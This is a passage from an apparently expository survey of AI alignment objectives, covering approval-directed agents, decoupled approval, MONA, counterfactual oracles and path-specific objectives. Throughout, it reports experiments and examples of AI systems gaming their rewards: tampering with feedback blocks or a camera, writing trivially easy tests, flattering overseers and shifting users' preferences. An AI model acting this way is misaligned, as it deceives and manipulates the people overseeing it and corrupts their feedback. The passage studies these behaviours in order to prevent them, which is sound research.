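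Smith quotes Simon Blackburn, who regards the hope of proving nasty people unreasonable as an occupational hazard of professional thinkers. Lewis also doubted that calling the requirement a "rational necessity" would help. Smith replies that even arithmetic ultimately depends on dispositions we have to take for granted, and that this doesn't make it arbitrary. He acknowledges that there may be no valid principles of the kind he needs. All our claims about what is right would then be false, strictly speaking, unless we changed what we meant by them. So his theory condemns the sadist only if reason requires concern for other people's pain, which Blackburn denies.

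The sadist is less of a puzzle if approval is only evidence of what is good, because he is then an unreliable judge. But to recognise that he is unreliable, we would need a way to know, without relying on his approval, that cruelty is wrong.

For an AI, the practical problem is the same on either view. If it sought the sadist's informed approval, it would help him hurt people, and giving him more information would only make him better at it. Harsanyi's exclusion of sadistic preferences would prevent this, but it rests on a moral judgement that doesn't come from informed approval. If the AI sought the approval of many people instead of one, they would usually outvote the sadist, provided that most of them aren't like him.

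### Evolution and human preferences

The preferences of people who are not sadists may also be an unreliable guide. In *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, Dale and Saad (2024) cite humanity's moral record as a reason to think that an AI aligned with human preferences could as easily cause a catastrophe as prevent one. Their main concern is where those preferences came from. In a thought experiment they adapt from Richard Joyce, you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discover that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief could still be true, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it.

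In evolutionary debunking arguments, natural selection takes the place of the pill. The premises are that natural selection shaped our values and that it favours whatever helps organisms to reproduce, whether or not this matches any moral truth. The conclusion is that our values are unjustified. Some of these arguments are narrow. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer use one against egoism but exempt impartial concern for everyone's welfare, and other philosophers have used such arguments against the desire for retribution and the preference for our own species. Joyce and Sharon Street direct theirs at moral values in general.

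Even a narrow argument could affect what an AI should do. If the preference for our own species is unjustified, an AI that follows human preferences will probably give too little weight to animals. A general argument would leave developers with nothing to aim at. They might try to avoid this problem by telling the AI to follow whichever moral theory is true, but choosing that instruction is itself a moral judgement, which evolution may also have distorted. Dale and Saad think the general arguments may be the least plausible, because they would require us to give up so much at once. But an unsound argument can still matter. An engineer whose evidence wrongly suggests that her values are baseless shouldn't simply build them into an AI.

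These arguments are most threatening if approval is supposed to be evidence of something independent of it. If approval makes things good, natural selection can't have led it away from the truth, because there was no separate truth. Nobody worries that evolution has misled us about etiquette, since our attitudes settle what good manners are. Street recommends this kind of view for morality.

The origins of our values could still matter on that view, because a fully informed judge would know about them. In an example of Carlsmith's, Betty is passionate about a cause but would abandon it if she realised she had adopted it to impress a friend. Someone who knew all the facts, including that natural selection had produced her loyalty to her own group, might likewise give up that loyalty, or she might decide it was worth keeping anyway.

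Dale and Saad favour what they call a parliamentary approach to alignment, named after proposals for handling moral uncertainty by giving rival moral views influence over decisions. They also suggest that the right target may depend on what an AI can affect. There may be nothing wrong with a personal assistant that follows its user's preferences if it can't significantly affect anyone else, but a system that could shape the future of humanity should not depend on the preferences of any one person.

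## Collecting the judgement before the action can affect it

An AI's developers have to decide when to ask for approval, as well as whose approval to seek. By the time people judge an action, it may already have changed what they know or want. The bookkeeper's client was talked out of caring about accuracy and rated this a 9 at the end of the month, but she would have rated it 0 if she had heard the whole plan beforehand.

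Several proposals therefore use the judgement people make before an action can affect that judgement. An AI can compare plans by predicting what its overseer would think of each one now. Developers can also collect ratings during training in a way that keeps an action from influencing its own rating.

### From utility functions to people

The idea was first used to protect programs rather than people. In 2011, Daniel Dewey described the observation-utility agent, which scores plans with its current utility function, and credited an earlier version to Nick Hay. In Christiano's approval-directed agent, the overseer takes the place of the utility function.

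| Judge | If the judge's later score counts | If the judge's present score counts |
|---|---|---|
| A program | The AI rewrites the program | The AI leaves the program alone (observation-utility agent) |
| A person | The AI deceives or changes the person | The AI rejects plans that the person would object to now (approval-directed agent) |

Dewey's agent doesn't have to know its utility function from the start. It can consider many candidates, weight each by its probability given the evidence, and choose the plan with the highest weighted average utility. This design protects the agent's scoring rule, but evidence about human values has to come from humans, and the design doesn't protect them. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) point out in *Embedded Agency* that such an agent could still want to drug people to make its job easier. For example, if it treats people's requests as evidence of their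 values, it could serve them much more easily after giving them a drug that made them content with very little.

Asking the present overseer about the plan would protect them too, since few people would agree to the drug. But it is difficult to get the overseer's opinion of every plan the AI considers.

### Byrnes's comparison with pride

In March 2026, Byrnes compared the approval-directed design with human pride. Suppose Alex admires Hugh, who prizes honesty. Alex would love Hugh's praise, and could get it by tricking Hugh into thinking Alex is honest. But the Hugh he imagines is appalled as soon as Alex thinks of the plan, so Alex drops it.

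Byrnes suggests that people have an innate drive, which he calls Approval Reward, that makes them enjoy thinking of themselves as someone an admired person would approve of. This drive can be stronger than the wish for actual praise. Some people stay honest when they are sure nobody will find out, or even when the people they care about most will despise them for it. Byrnes concludes that the design is compatible with high intelligence, because some human brains already work this way. The comparison gives less evidence about how reliable the design would be, and Byrnes admits that Alex might play the trick anyway.

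He also describes two problems he doesn't know how to solve. One is that no real person could do all the judging. A person on an ordinary day considers several plans a second, or millions a year, and a large AI workforce might consider trillions. The AI would also represent its plans in its own terms, which people may not be able to read. The AI would therefore have to consult a learned model that stands in for the overseer, and that model will sometimes be wrong.

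An AI that searches for the highest-rated plan will tend to find the stand-in's mistakes. If the stand-in badly overrates only one plan in a million, an AI that considers a billion plans will find about a thousand of these, all rated near the top. Alex has a milder version of this problem, since he acts on his idea of Hugh, which may be wrong, but he could correct it by talking to Hugh. Developers could likewise keep updating the stand-in with the overseer's latest opinions, but the updates would include any influence the AI had already had on the overseer.

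Even an accurate stand-in is limited by what the overseer understands. A more knowledgeable stand-in could judge more plans, but developers would have fewer human judgements to check it against.

### Rating one action while taking another

In training, developers can have the AI describe each action and wait for a supervisor to rate it before acting. Even if the action tampers with the ratings, the supervisor has already rated it. But the supervisor has to be available at every step. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) presents an early method that offers similar protection without making the AI wait.

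They used a model called a corrupt-feedback MDP, which adds two things to an ordinary Markov decision process: a question to the overseer, and a way for the answer to go wrong. Each step goes as follows:

1. In state s, the agent takes an action a, which leads to state s′.
2. The agent asks the overseer about an action k.
3. The overseer's true approval of k is δ(s, k), which takes long-term consequences into account.
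4. The agent receives d̃ = c(s′, k, δ(s, k)), where the corruption function c represents the effect of any tampering.

In ordinary training, the rated action k is the action a that the agent has just taken. If taking that action raises its own rating, training reinforces it. In decoupled approval, the agent draws a and k independently from the same policy and learns only from the rating of k. If a tampers with the ratings, it then raises the rating of whichever action was drawn as k.

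One version of the method, decoupled approval policy gradients or DA-PG, changes the policy's parameters θ by the rule

θ ← θ + α d̃ ∇ log π_θ(k | s)

where π_θ(k | s) is the probability of choosing k in state s, α sets the size of the change, and ∇ log π_θ(k | s) is the direction that makes k more likely. The higher the rating, the harder the update pushes the policy towards k.

Uesato and colleagues prove that tampering has no effect on the average update if it shifts every rating by the same amount, whichever action the question was about. Write c_s′ for the size of the shift in state s′, so that

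d̃ = δ(s, k) + c_s′

The average update, leaving out α, is then

E[d̃ ∇ log π(k | s)] = E[δ(s, k) ∇ log π(k | s)] + E[c_s′] × E[∇ log π(k | s)]

The last term is a product of two averages because the shift depends on a, and the agent chose k independently of a. The second of these averages is zero:

E[∇ log π(k | s)] = Σ π(k | s) ∇ log π(k | s) = Σ ∇π(k | s) = ∇1 = 0

The sums run over all actions k, and the last step holds because their probabilities always add up to 1. The shift therefore cancels, and on average the agent learns as if it had received the true ratings.

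Suppose an assistant can either answer honestly, which the overseer rates 8, or press a button, which the overseer rates 1. Pressing the button adds 10 points to the next rating to arrive. The assistant currently does each half the time.

| | Answer honestly | Press the button |
|---|---|---|
| True rating | 8 | 1 |
| Average rating received, asking about the action taken | 8 | 11 |
| Average rating received, drawing the two separately | 13 | 6 |

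With separate draws, the assistant has pressed the button half the time, so both ratings rise by 5 on average, and honesty is still rated 7 points higher. The overseer doesn't need to know that the button adds points.

### The Unlock Door experiment

Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a simulated 3D world. An agent moved around a room collecting small apples worth 1 point each. It could also stand on a sensor to unlock a door to a large apple worth 10 points. The simulation stored the agent's feedback as the distance between two blocks, which the agent could push or throw. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the feedback the agent received ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

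A neural network that had already learned the task from the true rewards supplied the approval, rather than a human. The researchers tried two kinds of learning algorithm, policy gradients and Q-learning. In Q-learning, the agent keeps an estimate of how good each action is.

| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average points |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
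| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradients (DA-PG) | 6% | 13.7 |
| True rewards that the agent could not alter | 6% | 14.8 |

DA-PG tampered no more often than an agent with nothing to gain by it, so its remaining 6% was probably accidental. But approval without decoupling had already removed most of the tampering. The approval agents had a horizon of one step, so they had no reason to seek out the blocks and tampered only when they came across them while doing the task.

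The learning rule also made a difference. The Q-learning version of decoupled approval corrects for the agent asking about some actions more often than others. Without this correction, the agent tampered in 19% of episodes instead of 12%, even though the overseer rated actions the same way in both cases. Developers therefore can't tell what an agent will learn to pursue just from how they rate it.

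These results are averages of two training runs for most methods. The simulated overseer was well informed and impossible to persuade. A human overseer would find the task harder, because rating an action the agent didn't take means imagining what would have followed.

### Persuasion that favours particular actions

The proof covers tampering that raises all ratings equally, as a broken meter or a good mood might. Persuasion usually affects some ratings more than others. For example, a chatbot that convinces its overseer that flattery is kind raises the rating of flattery in particular. Uesato and colleagues call such actions self-aggrandising and acknowledge that the proof's assumption doesn't hold for them.

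Suppose the overseer would rate an honest answer 8 and flattery 1, but hearing flattery adds 10 points to the rating of flattery and nothing to the rating of honesty. Let p be the share of the time that the chatbot flatters. With separate draws, the average ratings it receives are

honesty: 8

flattery: 1 + 10p

Flattery gets the higher average only if p is above 0.7. A chatbot that starts by flattering half the time will therefore learn to stop, whereas ordinary training would rate flattery 11 and teach the chatbot to always flatter. But the protection weakens as persuasion becomes more effective. If flattery added 100 points to its own rating, the chatbot would learn to flatter from any starting point above 7%.

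Uesato and colleagues suspect that one could still prove a guarantee when an agent rarely chooses self-aggrandising actions, and the example fits this. But the example assumes that the effect of flattery wears off after one rating. If the overseer stays convinced, flattery will get a high rating next time even if the chatbot hasn't just flattered anyone, and drawing the two actions separately will no longer help.

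### Removing later rewards with MONA

MONA, the one-step training method with a far-sighted overseer, rates the action that the AI actually takes. Farquhar and colleagues designed it to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an AI earns a high score in an undesired way by combining at least two steps that would not have been enough on their own. In each state s, the AI learns to choose the action a that maximises

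r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the overseer's forecast. Ordinary reinforcement learning would use the rewards that actually follow in place of r_A. The overseer may consult experts, run a forecasting exercise or ask the AI to explain itself, but may not wait to see how the action turns out.

Theorem 3.1 of the paper shows what this changes, using Everitt and colleagues' test for instrumental control incentives. For an action aᵢ that leads to state sᵢ, the paths from action to score are:

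```
ordinary:  aᵢ → sᵢ → sᵢ₊₁ → … → later rewards
MONA:      aᵢ → sᵢ → immediate reward
           aᵢ → sᵢ → approval
```

Ordinary training gives the AI an incentive to control every later state and reward, whereas MONA gives it an incentive to control only the immediate state, the immediate reward and the approval for its current action. The action still affects later states, but its score does not depend on them.

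In theory, the method need not make an AI less capable. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the overseer's estimates were perfect, MONA would find the best possible policy. If the overseer instead estimates how much reward a particular expert would get from the next state onwards, the AI will get at least as much as that expert would. In practice, the AI gives up good strategies whose value the overseer can't foresee, such as AlphaGo's Move 37.

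### Tests that are too easy

In one of the paper's experiments, a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, first wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. Another model rewarded the tests for being valid and correct, but not for covering the problem well. The program's reward depended mainly on how many of those tests it passed.

This arrangement encourages cheating. For example, one problem asks for a program that decides whether a triangle is isosceles. If all ten tests use isosceles triangles, a program that always answers "true" passes them all, even though every test is correct.

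The model learned to do this under ordinary reinforcement learning. Its measured reward rose, but its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. With MONA, the measured reward was lower, but the programs did better on those tests. Both methods used the same feedback and differed only in how they reinforced the choice of tests. Ordinary training used both the tests' rating and whether the program later passed them, while MONA used only the rating.

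The pattern held across ten training runs. But the model was already so good at such problems that it had little room to improve, so the researchers had told it to write incorrect solutions. They think this affected its learning in subtle ways. MONA also removed the model's reason to prefer easy tests without giving it any particular reason to write thorough ones, since both earned the same reward. A model that already tended to write easy tests might therefore have kept doing so.

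### Camera Dropbox and a learned overseer

Camera Dropbox is a small grid world in which an agent should push one block into a hole. The agent earns 1 point for each block that goes in and loses 0.01 for each step. A camera monitors the hole and ends the episode when it detects a block going in. The agent can earn the reward twice by interfering with the camera.

Farquhar and colleagues gave the agent an overseer whose approval came from a policy that does the task as intended. With a one-step horizon, the agent did the task properly. With longer horizons, it learned to tamper with the camera. When they added random errors to the overseer's estimates, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task at all, but even with large errors they could find a horizon that gave good performance without tampering. Someone who didn't already know what tampering looked like would have had trouble choosing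 that horizon.

It is generous to assume that the overseer already knows the right behaviour. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, March 2026) replaced this overseer with one that had to learn it. Heath trained two simple classifiers on examples of the agent's behaviour, one to predict how likely an action was to lead to the intended result and the other to predict how likely it was to lead to tampering. The difference between the two predictions served as the approval.

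| | Ordinary training | MONA, perfect overseer | MONA, best learned overseer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tampered with the camera | 91.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Did the task as intended | 7.7% | 99.9% | 11.9% |
| Training steps | About 1 million | About 1 million | 1,536 |

The figures for ordinary training and the perfect overseer come from data that Farquhar and colleagues released, so they confirm the original contrast but don't repeat the experiment. With the learned overseer, the agent didn't tamper, but it rarely did the task either. Heath attributes this mainly to very short training, and notes that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to tamper. With longer training, the agent might have learned the task or started tampering.

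Heath's overseer also learned from examples labelled as tampering or proper behaviour. MONA is supposed to help when nobody can recognise the bad behaviour, so a harder test would leave out those labels. The experiment therefore does not show whether a realistic overseer can supply enough foresight for MONA to produce a capable agent.

### Making the current step look good

Theorem 3.1 leaves the AI with an incentive to make its current action look better than it is, because the approval for that action still counts. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that MONA can't fix sycophancy in single answers. A one-step horizon would not have stopped the model in Wen and colleagues' study from learning to argue convincingly for wrong answers.

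The overseer may learn something important by asking the AI to explain its plan, but the explanation also gives the AI more room to persuade. The researchers accept that explanations can make single-step reward hacking more likely, but still count them as a legitimate way to form an approval.

Developers can reduce the problem by making the steps smaller. The argument for MONA is partly that people find it easier to judge a single step than a long strategy, which holds only if each step is small enough to understand. Each step must also be too small for the AI to do unacceptable damage within it. A bookkeeping assistant, for example, might need approval for each payment instead of for a month's accounts. For a system far more capable than people, nobody knows how small the steps would have to be.

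Small steps can still add up to something that nobody would have approved. Suppose an assistant suggests a slightly laxer rule for checking invoices each week, and the owner judges each suggestion by the standards she has that week. By the end of the year, she may accept a rule that she would have rejected in January. Under MONA, the assistant has no incentive to plan this drift, but it can happen as a side effect because her judgement comes before the current action but after all the earlier ones, which may have changed her standards.

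Removing an incentive also doesn't guarantee good behaviour. A model may have picked up aims from other parts of its training, and could pursue a long plan that MONA never rewarded. Farquhar and colleagues also show that a short-sighted agent can take the first step of a harmful strategy by chance, because that step looks good in itself. They consider this much less dangerous than training that searches for such strategies, which seems right as long as the steps that look good don't regularly lead toward them.

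### Foresight against hindsight

An overseer who can't see how an action turned out has less information for judging it. Liang and colleagues' hindsight method, RLHS, shows evaluators a simulated outcome before they rate a chatbot's advice. Farquhar and colleagues argue that, for future systems, showing evaluators the outcome is riskier than withholding it, because the AI can shape what they see.

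In one experiment, the trained model did the first half of a task and a second, frozen model finished it. The result then served as the approval for the first half. Reward hacking returned even though the trained model still had a one-step horizon, because it learned to steer the frozen model into a result that scored well for the wrong reasons. Approval that depends on outcomes rewards any method that produces those outcomes, even one the overseer would have objected to.

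Farquhar and colleagues describe six ways to produce approval, in roughly decreasing order of safety:

1. The overseer judges whether the action would help if the overseer had to finish the task.
2. The overseer predicts how useful the action will be if the AI carries on.
3. The overseer relies on a stronger predictor, such as a research team or a prediction market.
4. The overseer finishes the task in a simulation and sees the result.
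5. The AI finishes the task in a simulation and the overseer sees the result.
6. The AI finishes the task in the real world and the overseer uses its final reward.

The last option amounts to ordinary reinforcement learning. They expect the second to be right in many cases, and used it in their main experiments, because people can often recognise a good plan that they couldn't have produced. The prediction market is riskier than it looks because traders who noticed a way to cheat would forecast a high reward, and the overseer would approve the action without knowing why. RLHS is closest to the fourth option, since the user acts on the chatbot's advice and a simulation supplies the result. The danger with that option is that the AI nudges the person into completing a strategy that neither the person nor the overseer understands.

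The argument for judging in hindsight is that judging in foresight has failed with real people, such as the buyers in Liang and colleagues' shopping study. Farquhar and colleagues would rely on scalable oversight to handle such errors, for instance by giving the buyer an assistant that checks the chatbot's claims. That might work for televisions, where the facts are easy to look up, but the safety of foresight would then depend on how good the checking is.

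Each kind of rating corrects a mistake that the other misses, as two earlier examples show.

| What the AI does | Rating before the outcome | Rating after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Tells a buyer that a television has an 8K screen when it doesn't | High, because the buyer believes it | Low, because the buyer has the wrong screen |
| Shows Bob conspiracy theories | −100, because he objects | +100, because he now believes them |

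Hindsight helps the buyer because the purchase changes what she knows but not what she wants from a television. It doesn't help Bob, because the outcome changes Bob himself, and he is the one giving the rating. We could instead show Bob, before he changes, a forecast of what he would become. He would then have the relevant information and would presumably still object.

This would keep the AI from winning approval by changing Bob, but not from arranging outcomes that only look good. In Farquhar and colleagues' frozen model, that problem arises even though what the overseer wants doesn't change. The problem is more serious the more easily the AI can produce a result that looks good but isn't. Judging in hindsight is fairly safe when a chatbot recommends televisions, because it cannot alter them. An AI that manages a company's accounts can affect nearly every figure the owner would use to judge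 the year, so she would do better to approve its methods in advance.

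## Scoring by the approval people would have given without the AI's influence

Counterfactual approval is the approval a person would have given if the AI had not influenced them. Suppose a business owner approves her AI's methods in January, then learns more and changes her mind about what the business is for by December. An AI that keeps using her January opinions ignores these changes, while one that uses her December opinions has a reason to influence them. Counterfactual approval is meant to avoid both problems by using the opinions she would have held in December without the AI's influence.

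### Predicting the uninfluenced judge

To build such an objective, developers choose an inaction policy, which says what the AI does when it does nothing. They then predict how the person would develop under that policy, and score the AI's real actions by the ratings this predicted person would give them. In their 2024 paper on changing reward functions, Carroll and colleagues call this natural-shifts reward. The AI chooses the policy π that maximises

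E[ Σₜ Σ_θ P(θₜ = θ | π_noop) · R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) ]

Here π_noop is the policy of inaction, and P(θₜ = θ | π_noop) is the probability that the person would be in cognitive state θ at time t if the AI did nothing. R_θ gives the ratings of a person in that state. These ratings apply to the AI's real actions and their real effects on the world, but the AI can't change how much weight each state's ratings get.

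Suppose the bookkeeping assistant considers talking the owner out of caring about accuracy. Without the assistant, she would have an 80% chance of still being strict at the end of the month and a 20% chance of having relaxed on her own. The strict owner would rate the talk 0 and the relaxed one 6, so the talk scores 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 6 = 1.2. If the talk works, the real owner will rate it 9, but that rating doesn't count toward the score.

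The formula keeps the AI from influencing the judge, but it doesn't ensure that she knows the relevant facts. A cognitive state includes beliefs, so an owner who would never have heard about the bookkeeping error can't lower her approval of the assistant because of it. Developers still have to give the predicted person those facts, in a form the AI doesn't choose.

### Oracles whose answers nobody reads

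*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposed an early design of this kind, for predictions instead of approval. An oracle is an AI that only answers questions, but its answers can still influence the world, as when a prediction comes true because people believe it. The paper's counterfactual oracle earns a reward only when nobody reads its answer. This happens at random, with a small probability, and is called an erasure event. An automatic system then waits for the outcome and scores the hidden answer. The rest of the time, the oracle shuts down with no reward before people read its answer.

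The reward is

R = I_E · S(F, o)

where I_E is 1 if an erasure happens and 0 otherwise, F is the quantity in question, and o is the oracle's answer. S is a scoring rule, such as −(F − o)², that gives the best expected score for stating the true expected value. The oracle therefore does best to answer E[F | E], the value it expects if nobody reads the answer. An answer that manipulates its readers earns nothing.

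Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network as a counterfactual oracle, which was rewarded only for the accuracy of predictions that nobody read. It predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people could read a prediction, a company earned 70% of what it would otherwise have earned plus 60% of the predicted figure. A company that would have earned 6 therefore earned 7.8 after the oracle published a prediction of 6. The oracle's error fell to zero for hidden predictions but not for published ones. If the reward had depended on published predictions, the best prediction for that company would have been 10.5, because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. That prediction would have been right only because people read it. The counterfactual oracle avoids this by predicting what a company would earn if nobody read the prediction.

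*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) represents the design as two copies of the world, one in which people read the answer and one in which they don't. The reward depends only on the second copy, so the oracle has no incentive to influence the first. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which erasures happen only in the world model the AI plans with. Users never lose an answer, but the AI's incentives depend on that model instead of on real erasures.

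### Learning a standard without steering it

An AI that learns what people want while acting can also influence what it learns. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) calls this feedback tampering and lists it alongside rewriting the reward program and falsifying its inputs. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Tom Everitt and colleagues proposed counterfactual reward functions as one remedy. The AI learns its reward function from the feedback the user would have given if the AI had followed a default policy, instead of the feedback the user actually gives.

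*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) defines two properties that a reward-learning process should have. Such a process takes a history h (everything the AI has done and observed) and assigns a probability to each possible reward function R.

- **Uninfluenceable:** the AI can discover the right reward function but not affect it. There is a fixed rule P(R | μ) linking each possible environment μ to reward functions, and P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) P(μ | h), summed over environments.
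- **Unriggable:** the AI can't change what it expects to learn. The expected reward function is the same whatever policy the AI follows.

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but some unriggable processes are influenceable. In the paper's example, a child will become a banker or a doctor, depending on what one parent says when asked. A banking career brings a reward of 10, and a medical career brings 1.

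| What the parents would say | Uninfluenceable? | Unriggable? |
|---|---|---|
| Both "banker" or both "doctor", with even odds | Yes | Yes |
| Each "banker" or "doctor", independently, with even odds | No | Yes |
| Mother "banker", father "doctor", for certain | No | No |

If the parents agree, the child learns a fact by asking either one. If they are certain to disagree, the child's choice of parent determines the career, so the child asks the mother, whose answer leads to a higher score. The child would still ask her if doing so lost 3 points in either career, because it would score 7 rather than the 1 it would get by asking the father. But by the standards of both careers, this leaves the child worse off than asking the father, which carries no penalty.

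In the middle case, the chance of hearing "banker" is one half whichever parent the child asks, so the child can't push the average either way. But if the parents disagree, the right career isn't settled until the child chooses which one to ask. Armstrong and colleagues use chess to show why this matters. A coin toss decides which side an AI plays, and the AI normally earns a reward if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can switch the reward to the other side. The chance that the reward will be for a white win stays at one half, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the AI makes the switch.

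An assistant could similarly change its clients' standards by persuading those with messy books to stop caring about neatness and those with tidy books to care more. The average standard would stay the same, but more clients would be satisfied.

Armstrong and colleagues show that a counterfactual construction can make any learning process uninfluenceable. For example, we could set a child's career to whatever the father would say if asked today, whether or not the child asks him. The child could then learn the answer but not choose it. Suppose the parents disagree, and the mother would say "banker". Using her answer instead would make the child a banker, so the outcome is controlled by whoever decides which parent's answer counts.

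### Removing one path from the score

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) treats several of these proposals as versions of one method. It calls part of the world delicate if it is hard to say what we want for it and easy to harm it deliberately, as with a person's political beliefs. The method removes the AI's reason to control those beliefs without specifying which beliefs are good.

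In Everitt and colleagues' diagram of a recommender, posts affect clicks both directly and by changing the user's opinions. A path-specific objective counts only the direct effect. If Z is the delicate state, a the AI's action and ā a default action, the AI maximises

U(a, Z_ā) instead of U(a, Z_a)

so it gets the score its action would have earned if the user's opinions had developed as they would under the default. Recall the inflammatory posts that got 50 clicks but would have got only 30 from a user whose opinions recipes had shaped. With recipes as the default, the inflammatory posts score 30. If the recipes themselves get 35 clicks, the system shows recipes.

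Developers can estimate Z_ā by simulating a default policy they trust, by using a rule for how opinions usually drift, or by assuming opinions will stay as they are now. On this account, counterfactual reward functions use the first approach. Decoupled approval, which collects ratings of one action while the agent takes another, also uses it, with the agent's own policy as the default.

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the result with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long route earns 1 point and a short one earns 10, but a person is blocking the short one. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and takes the short route. A path-specific agent, scored as if the person were still in the way, gains nothing by pushing and takes the long route. If the person falls in by accident, however, the agent takes the short route past them, because it has no incentive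 to pull them out. Similarly, an assistant that judges its work each day by the standards its owner held that morning has no reason to lower them, but it will serve lower standards if they slip on their own.

The method is safe only if the AI's unintended effects on the delicate state are mostly harmless, a condition that Farquhar and colleagues call stability. This condition didn't hold in their simulated recommender, where users became more interested in whatever they saw. Path-specific objectives slowed the drift in users' preferences without meaningfully reducing accuracy, but didn't stop it. Even random recommendations caused some drift.

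### A recommender with a penalty for changing its users

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, tried to measure how much a recommender changes people's tastes. Ideally, they would compare its users with people who could see and absorb all the available content and decide for themselves how their tastes developed. Nobody has data on such people, so the researchers substituted people who receive random recommendations. They call the changes in these people's tastes natural preference shifts.

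Their recommender maximised the sum of three measures of how well its choices suited a user's tastes: those at the time, those the user started with, and those the user would have had with random recommendations. They tested it on simulated users who all started with similar tastes. Users with certain other tastes chose more predictably, so a recommender could gain by moving users towards those tastes. The table gives average totals over each user's history.

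| Recommender | By tastes at the time | By initial tastes | By natural tastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step horizon, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon recommender without a penalty was the most engaging, but its users would originally have found its choices worthless. The penalty reduced that engagement by about 30%. The gains in the other two columns are less surprising, since the researchers trained the recommender on those measures.

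Random recommendations also changed the "natural" users, moving them away from their starting point in the opposite direction from the trained recommenders. The baseline is therefore another influence on users, which the researchers chose because no recommender was optimising it.

### Eight choices of judge

Natural-shifts reward is one of eight objectives that Carroll and colleagues compared in 2024. The objectives differ mainly in whose ratings count.

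| Objective | Whose ratings count | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each step, as they then are | With a long enough horizon, it pays to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist |
| Final reward | The person at the end, rating everything | The AI gains by producing a final self who approves; with Bob, one step is enough |
| Initial reward | The person at the start, rating everything | It entrenches early wishes, and can make the later person miserable |
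| Natural-shifts reward | The person as they would have developed under inaction | It can't credit an improvement that the uninfluenced person wouldn't value, and can still cause harmful influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each step, but the AI must leave their development exactly as it would have been | Often only inaction, or something close to it, meets the condition |
| Myopic reward | The person now, rating one step | It still rewards clickbait, and makes the AI less capable |
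| Privileged reward | One cognitive state that the designers consider correct | Someone has to choose that state, and the AI may still push the person out of it |
| ParetoUD | Every self the person could become, each of whom must find the AI at least as good as inaction | Often only inaction qualifies |

Existing systems don't match these rows exactly. Carroll and colleagues compare standard chatbot training to final reward if each word counts as a step, because raters judge an answer after reading all of it. If each whole answer counts as a step, the training looks more like myopic reward.

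### The reluctant poet

Carroll and colleagues adapted one of their examples from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In it, a character named Derek has the greatest ambition of being a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy, but he isn't pursuing it. His AI assistant could motivate him to, but once he lives as a poet, he dislikes it.

The following numbers are invented. The ambitious Derek rates each month as a poet at +10, and the Derek living as one rates it at −10. Both rate a month without poetry at 0. If the assistant starts encouraging him in January, he is a poet from February to December. If it ever stops, he gives up poetry after another month and his old ambition returns.

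| Whose ratings count | Encourage him all year | Leave him alone |
|---|---|---|
| Derek in January | +110 | 0 |
| Derek as he would have been without the assistant | +110 | 0 |
| Derek each month, as he then is | −110 | 0 |

If the assistant is scored by Derek's January wishes, it turns him into a poet and keeps him one. It gains nothing by changing how he feels about poetry, but he has to live as a poet to satisfy his earlier self, and living that way changes him. Counterfactual approval gives the same result, because without the assistant he would have spent the year still dreaming of being a poet. So an AI that cannot influence its judge can still have a reason to push the actual person into a state they dislike.

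Final reward is no better, because the assistant would encourage Derek for most of the year and stop in December. His ambition would then return, and he would approve, in hindsight, of eleven unhappy months.

Encouraging Derek for a few months seems reasonable, since he wanted to be a poet even if it made him unhappy. But under initial reward, his unhappiness would never count, however long it lasted. If he begged the assistant to stop after twenty years, it would still judge his request by the wishes he had before he tried poetry. Real-time reward would spare Derek this, but it would also lead the assistant to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist.

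### Entrenching initial preferences

If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI learns his preferences, the AI maximizes initial reward by continuing to show him conspiracy material. If something else changes his mind, the AI still scores highest under his old preferences by showing him the material again, which also makes him a conspiracy theorist again. Relearning his preferences periodically may not help, since by then he would again say he wants to see more.

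An AI can also prevent a change in preferences before it starts. Carroll and colleagues describe a cooking game in which a person and a robot work together. The person can put onions in pots or deliver finished dishes, and comes to like whichever job they do. Suppose a player who initially likes only deliveries decides to pick up an onion. This would help the team, but it would also lead the player to like onion work, which has no value under the initial preferences. A robot scored by those preferences would score higher by blocking the player from the onions.

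Natural-shifts reward can remove this incentive. If the player would have tried the onions without the robot's interference, the predicted player comes to like them, so blocking the real player no longer increases the robot's reward.

Tomašev and colleagues' 2026 model of people and their assistants also includes sudden shocks, such as a new technology or an ecological crisis, that make old values a poor fit. In the model, an assistant that holds its users to a record of their past values with constant strength can keep them from adapting in time. Tomašev and colleagues favour alignment that changes with circumstances. The model specifies which values suit which circumstances, but for a real assistant, someone would have to decide that.

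### Letting every possible self object

Carroll and colleagues' last objective allows an AI to change people, but only in ways that all their possible selves would welcome. A policy π is unambiguously desirable if

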